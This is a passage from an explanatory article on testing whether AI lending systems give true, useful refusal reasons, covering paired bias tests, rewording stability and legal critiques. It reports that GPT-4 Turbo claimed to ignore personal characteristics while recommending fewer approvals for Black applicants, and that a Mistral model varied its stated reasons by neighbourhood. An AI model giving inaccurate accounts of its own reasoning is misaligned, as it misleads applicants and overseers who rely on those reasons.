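- keep test: s(x) − s(x with only the named factors kept)
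- removal test: s(x) − s(x with the named factors removed)

A faithful explanation should have a low result on the first two and a high result on the third. The paper constructs a case with four factors and a score of 20, and compares three explanations that each put two factors at the top:

| Factors named | Prediction test (lower is better) | Keep test (lower is better) | Removal test (higher is better) |
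|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. Removing factor 1 alone lowers the score by 12, far more than removing any other single factor, but removing factors 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19 because they interact. The numbers are invented to produce this conflict, so they do not show how often it occurs with real loan files.

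The paper concludes that calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify what the explanation claims. A list of reasons can mean that the refusal depended on those factors, which the removal test checks, or that those factors were enough to cause it, which the keep test checks. The choice of which claim to test has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

For an American notice, the removal test seems the best starting point. The prediction test sets a higher standard than Regulation B, which does not require lenders to state how much each factor counted. The keep test is a useful second check on whether the notice is complete. If the named factors alone would not come close to causing a refusal, the lender has probably left something out.

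Unrealistic applications and correlated factors can make a true reason look false or a false one look true, and they also cause problems for SHAP. If the lender lowers the applicant's monthly debt payments from 1,280 to 960 but the note still mentions "payments that eat up 40% of my income", the contradiction may affect a language model's prediction. If the lender deletes the two late payments but leaves a credit bureau score that already reflects them, the predicted risk may barely change. The lender should change such factors together and have a person read a sample of the altered applications.

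### Change what the notice leaves out

The next step is to change factors that the notice does not mention, including those ranked just below the stated reasons, protected traits such as race and sex, and stand-ins for those traits such as names and neighbourhoods. According to the legislative history that *Navigating Disagreement* cites, one purpose of American refusal notices was to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves. The notices can't serve that purpose if a lender can cite debt when the real reason was the applicant's race.

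A paired test runs the same application twice with one detail changed, so other differences between applicants don't affect the result. Comparing approval rates between groups is not enough, because the groups may also differ in income, debts and credit history. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals. Factors missing from the data explained at least some of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points.

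Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested whether race affected a model's lending recommendations, using 1,000 real mortgage applications. They made three versions of each application with different invented credit scores, and labelled each version once as from a Black applicant and once as from a white one, which made 6,000 cases. GPT-4 Turbo, their main model, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. When the researchers asked the same model whether it would discriminate, the answer was that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics.

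They also express the approval gap in credit score points, but their figures conflict, so the gap in percentage points is safer to cite. The August 2025 version of the paper gives about 52 points, while slides for a January 2026 talk by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) give 120. The results in the slides support the larger figure. An increase of one standard deviation in the credit score, about 61 points, raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points, so a gap of 8.5 percentage points corresponds to about 121 credit score points.

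Weaker signals of race had smaller effects. Names that most people perceive as Black lowered approvals by 1.3 percentage points and raised interest rates by 0.10 percentage points. Naming a city with a large Black population raised rates by 0.06 percentage points but had no clear effect on approvals. A lender that tested only cities and looked only at approvals would have found no clear effect, so such a result for one proxy is only weak evidence that race doesn't influence decisions.

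Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to directly use general-purpose models for mortgage decisions, and GPT-4 Turbo is now old. However, they found similar patterns in eight models from three developers.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested models' stated reasons as well as their decisions. They took 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had refused in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They then made a second version of each, changing the location to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four small open models refused the original versions significantly more often than the altered ones, by up to 20.6 percentage points.

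The fourth model, from the French company Mistral, treated both versions almost equally in its decisions but gave different reasons. In one comparison, among applications it refused in both versions, it cited "other" as a reason for 51.3% of those set in Hispanic neighbourhoods of New York and 7.7% of the same applications set in white neighbourhoods. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. An audit that compared only decisions would have missed these differences in the stated reasons.

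These results may overstate what a lender would see. The applications had no credit scores, which could have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts did not use the format each model was trained on. The paired neighbourhoods also differed slightly in income, so race may not explain the whole gap.

Agarwal and colleagues use McNemar's test to tell a pattern from chance. The test ignores pairs where both versions get the same decision. Suppose a lender runs 200 pairs, and the model refuses only version A in 12 of them and only version B in 3. If the difference between the versions did not matter, the 15 disagreements should split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time. A lender cannot make this comparison if it tests only refused applications, because every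 change it sees will be from refusal to approval.

Instructions to avoid bias had different effects in the two studies. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Agarwal and colleagues told one Llama model to ignore the neighbourhood, and its average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points. When they told it to act as a fair-lending examiner, the gap rose to 14.1. Such instructions also made the models more likely to give "other" as a reason for minority neighbourhoods. A lender that adds such an instruction therefore has to repeat the paired test with it.

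### Reword and rerun

The lender should also rewrite free text without changing its facts. Priest had two language models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three systems then decided whether the company should pay money, take some other action or do nothing. The results for 1,000 complaints held back for the final test were:

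| System | Two versions get different decisions about money | Complaints with at least one disagreement among 36 versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev, which returns probabilities | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

Testing each file with only one rewording would miss most of the unstable files. The average gap between groups, such as writers with and without a college education, was never more than half a percentage point, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A lender that measured only group averages would conclude that wording hardly mattered, even though some applicants lost loans because of it.

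Rewriting can change facts by accident. If "out of work from March to June" becomes "out of work for a while", the rewrite loses a detail that could matter. Two other language models checked a sample of Priest's rewrites. One flagged material changes in 3.3% of them, the other in 11.7%. After Priest removed every flagged rewrite, GPT-4o-mini still gave conflicting answers 94% as often as before, so altered facts were not the main cause.

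Priest also edited facts that should matter, for instance by adding a documented bank error that cost the customer money. These edits had at least 49 times the effect of the largest difference between styles. A lender should include a check like this. If it adds six late payments to a file and the score doesn't change, something is wrong with the test.

Rewriting every note in one plain style before giving it to the model cut GPT-4o-mini's education and social-status gaps by about 90%. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, and Priest found no clear improvement in the stability of individual decisions. If a refusal depends on the wording of the note, a person should decide the case.

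### Carry out the advice

A notice can give a true reason that does not help the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for American public housing. The family's assets exceed the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. Google's Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason. That reason was true, and the model cited the correct regulation, but a family that brought its assets under the limit would be refused again because of the home.

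The same could happen to the example applicant if the lender had a rule against more than one late payment in addition to its 35% debt limit. Advice works only if it addresses every ground that is enough by itself for a refusal.

Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on 420 refusals under seven sets of rules covering public benefits and access to computer systems. When several reasons applied, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason would still have left a person who acted on them refused. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct could not identify these explanations better than chance. GPT-6 Luna, used as a judge, did little better than chance when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, it separated useful explanations from useless ones with an AUC of 0.97.

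The strongest models' explanations contained enough information for a successful change in 92% to 99% of cases, but in only 84% on average when there were four or more independent grounds. This measure is generous because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it doesn't suggest. In a stricter test, three small models had to tell people exactly what to change. When Arunkumar V applied those changes as written, 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

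Asking a model to list every rule that caused the refusal helped all the open models that had much room to improve. A lender can do better because it controls the decision system. It can search for changes that lead to approval, run the altered application to confirm the result, and use the language model only to word the advice. It should then test the finished letter by changing the application exactly as the letter advises and running it again, because even when the three small models were given the smallest change that would lead to approval, their advice worked only 30% to 69% of the time.

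The altered application also has to include the side effects of following the advice. If the applicant pays off a credit card and closes it, their debt payments fall, but their total credit limit also falls, so they may be using a larger share of it. The lender can later check how many people who followed its advice and reapplied were approved, though people who expected to succeed may have been more likely to reapply.

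### Check that applicants can understand and dispute the notice

There is less evidence on how refused applicants understand these explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports what legal experts expected of explanations under the GDPR. It makes recommendations on the choice, content and presentation of explanations, and lists the right to contest an explanation as an open legal question. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites earlier work in which lawyers struggled to make sense of passages that explanation tools had highlighted. Applicants would probably struggle too, but neither paper tested that.

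A lender can test its notices cheaply by giving them to 30 people similar to its applicants and asking which fact counted against the applicant, which document would show whether that fact was right, and how to dispute it. Asking whether the notice is clear is less useful, since people may say yes without being able to answer these questions. Some of the test files should contain a planted error, such as a payment marked late that the bank statement shows was on time, to see how many readers find it.

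Readers can also be satisfied with a false explanation. If the lender includes some notices with deliberately wrong reasons and readers find them as convincing as the other notices, their satisfaction is not evidence that the stated reasons are true. Arunkumar V used language models as simulated readers, which may help a lender discard bad drafts but does not show what people understand.

Finally, the lender should follow some real disputes to the end. If an applicant proves that a late payment was an error, the lender should correct the record, rerun the model and reconsider the refusal. A notice that cites "unstable work" fails this check if no document could disprove the claim.

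### An invented audit of 200 refusals

Suppose a lender runs these tests on 200 refusals chosen at random. In 168 cases (84%), changing the factors given as reasons moves the score as claimed. In 12 (6%), changing a factor that the notice did not mention turns the refusal into an approval.

Because 200 is only a sample, the true share of such reversals could be higher or lower than 6%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

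(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 3.5% to 10.2%. If the lender refuses 5,000 people a year, an unstated factor may be decisive for about 170 to 510 of them.

The two counts can overlap. An applicant's debt may have raised the risk score, as stated in the notice, even though a change of name would have led to approval. If all 12 reversals are among the 168, only 156 notices pass both tests. The other 32 notices are unacceptable despite the 84% pass rate, since every applicant has a right to accurate reasons.

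The lender should first sort the 32 by cause. Some altered applications may have been unrealistic, or a correlated factor may have hidden the effect. The lender can fix those tests and rerun them. For the rest, it should find the actual reasons and send corrected notices. If the same method of choosing reasons produced most of the errors, the lender should stop using that method and recheck the other notices that relied on it.

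The 12 reversals are more urgent. The lender should rerun each one several times and in several wordings, because a few may be unstable decisions that any edit could have changed. If a refusal is unstable, the lender should send the file to a person. If the reversal is consistent and the factor is lawful, such as time in the job, the notice probably left out a principal reason. The lender should correct the notice and check whether other notices omitted the same factor.

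If the factor is a protected trait or a stand-in for one, the lender should stop the model from refusing anyone, have people decide the 12 applications again without seeing the model's answers, and test every refusal the model has made since that version went into use. The lender should also run paired tests on approved applications, because the same factor may have raised their interest rates. Deleting the trait from the file or telling the model to ignore it is not enough, since a stand-in may have the same effect. In a model with named concepts, switching off the concept for the trait may also fail, because information about the trait can leak into other concepts.

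After the repair, the lender needs a fresh random sample, because it may have fitted the repair to the first 200 cases. Even with no reversals in the new sample, the true rate could be as high as about 1.9% by the same formula. A larger sample would narrow the range.

### True reasons for bad decisions

The stated reason for a refusal can pass all these tests even if the refusal is a mistake. If the lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 35% of income, "your debt payments are 40% of your income" is a faithful explanation. It does not show whether people at 40% default more often, whether the limit makes sense for someone with very low rent, or whether this applicant would have repaid.

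Górski makes this objection using credit scoring as an example. A court judgment sets out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not the judge's neurons or mood. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report the expert's opinion. Górski argues that explaining a model's factors and weights is like describing the judge's neurons, because it shows how the system reached its result but does not justify it. A lender can therefore satisfy the letter of the law without giving the applicant any arguments to use. Górski would read the EU right to an explanation as including a justification.

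Other legal scholars are also doubtful. *Lost in Translation* (2024) calls explainable AI (XAI) an insufficient and even risky tool for protecting rights. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that explanation rights reassure people but mislead them, because legal and machine reasoning do not match. A 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber is subtitled "the law-XAI translation gap". *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, examines what European law requires of explanations.

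Górski is right that a list of weights gives an applicant little basis for contesting a refusal. But a justification alone would be worse, because a lender could write a persuasive one for almost any applicant with heavy debts, including someone the model had refused because of the wording of a note. The applicant needs to know what caused the refusal before anyone can usefully discuss whether that cause justified it. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit invented facts. Those drafts would need the same tests as any other stated reasons.

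Combining faithful reasons with human review and outcome testing answers the objection better. A true reason gives the reviewer something to check. If the notice cites debt and the applicant shows that they have paid off a loan, the reviewer can recalculate the ratio. The reviewer also needs the authority to make an exception if the applicant argues that the 35% limit is unreasonable in their case. The lender should count how often reviewers change decisions, because a review that never changes one is probably a formality.

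Outcome testing compares decisions with what borrowers later did. Bowen and colleagues examined 1,000 real mortgages and found no significant difference in missed payments between Black and white borrowers. But when given the borrowers' race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended interest rates about 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with the same credit score, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio. An explanation of one loan could have revealed that race affected the rate, but repayment records were needed to show that the higher rate did not reflect higher risk.

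Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so the lender cannot check its refusals this way unless it approves some of those applicants. It could lend to a small random group just below the passing score, although borrowers who default would be worse off. In the first section's example, a repaid loan earns 900 and a default costs 8,100. If the model gives 100 such applicants a 12% risk of default, the lender should expect to lose an average of about 180 per loan, or 18,000 in total. If only six of them default instead of 12, the model has probably been refusing people the lender should have approved, even if its notices were accurate.
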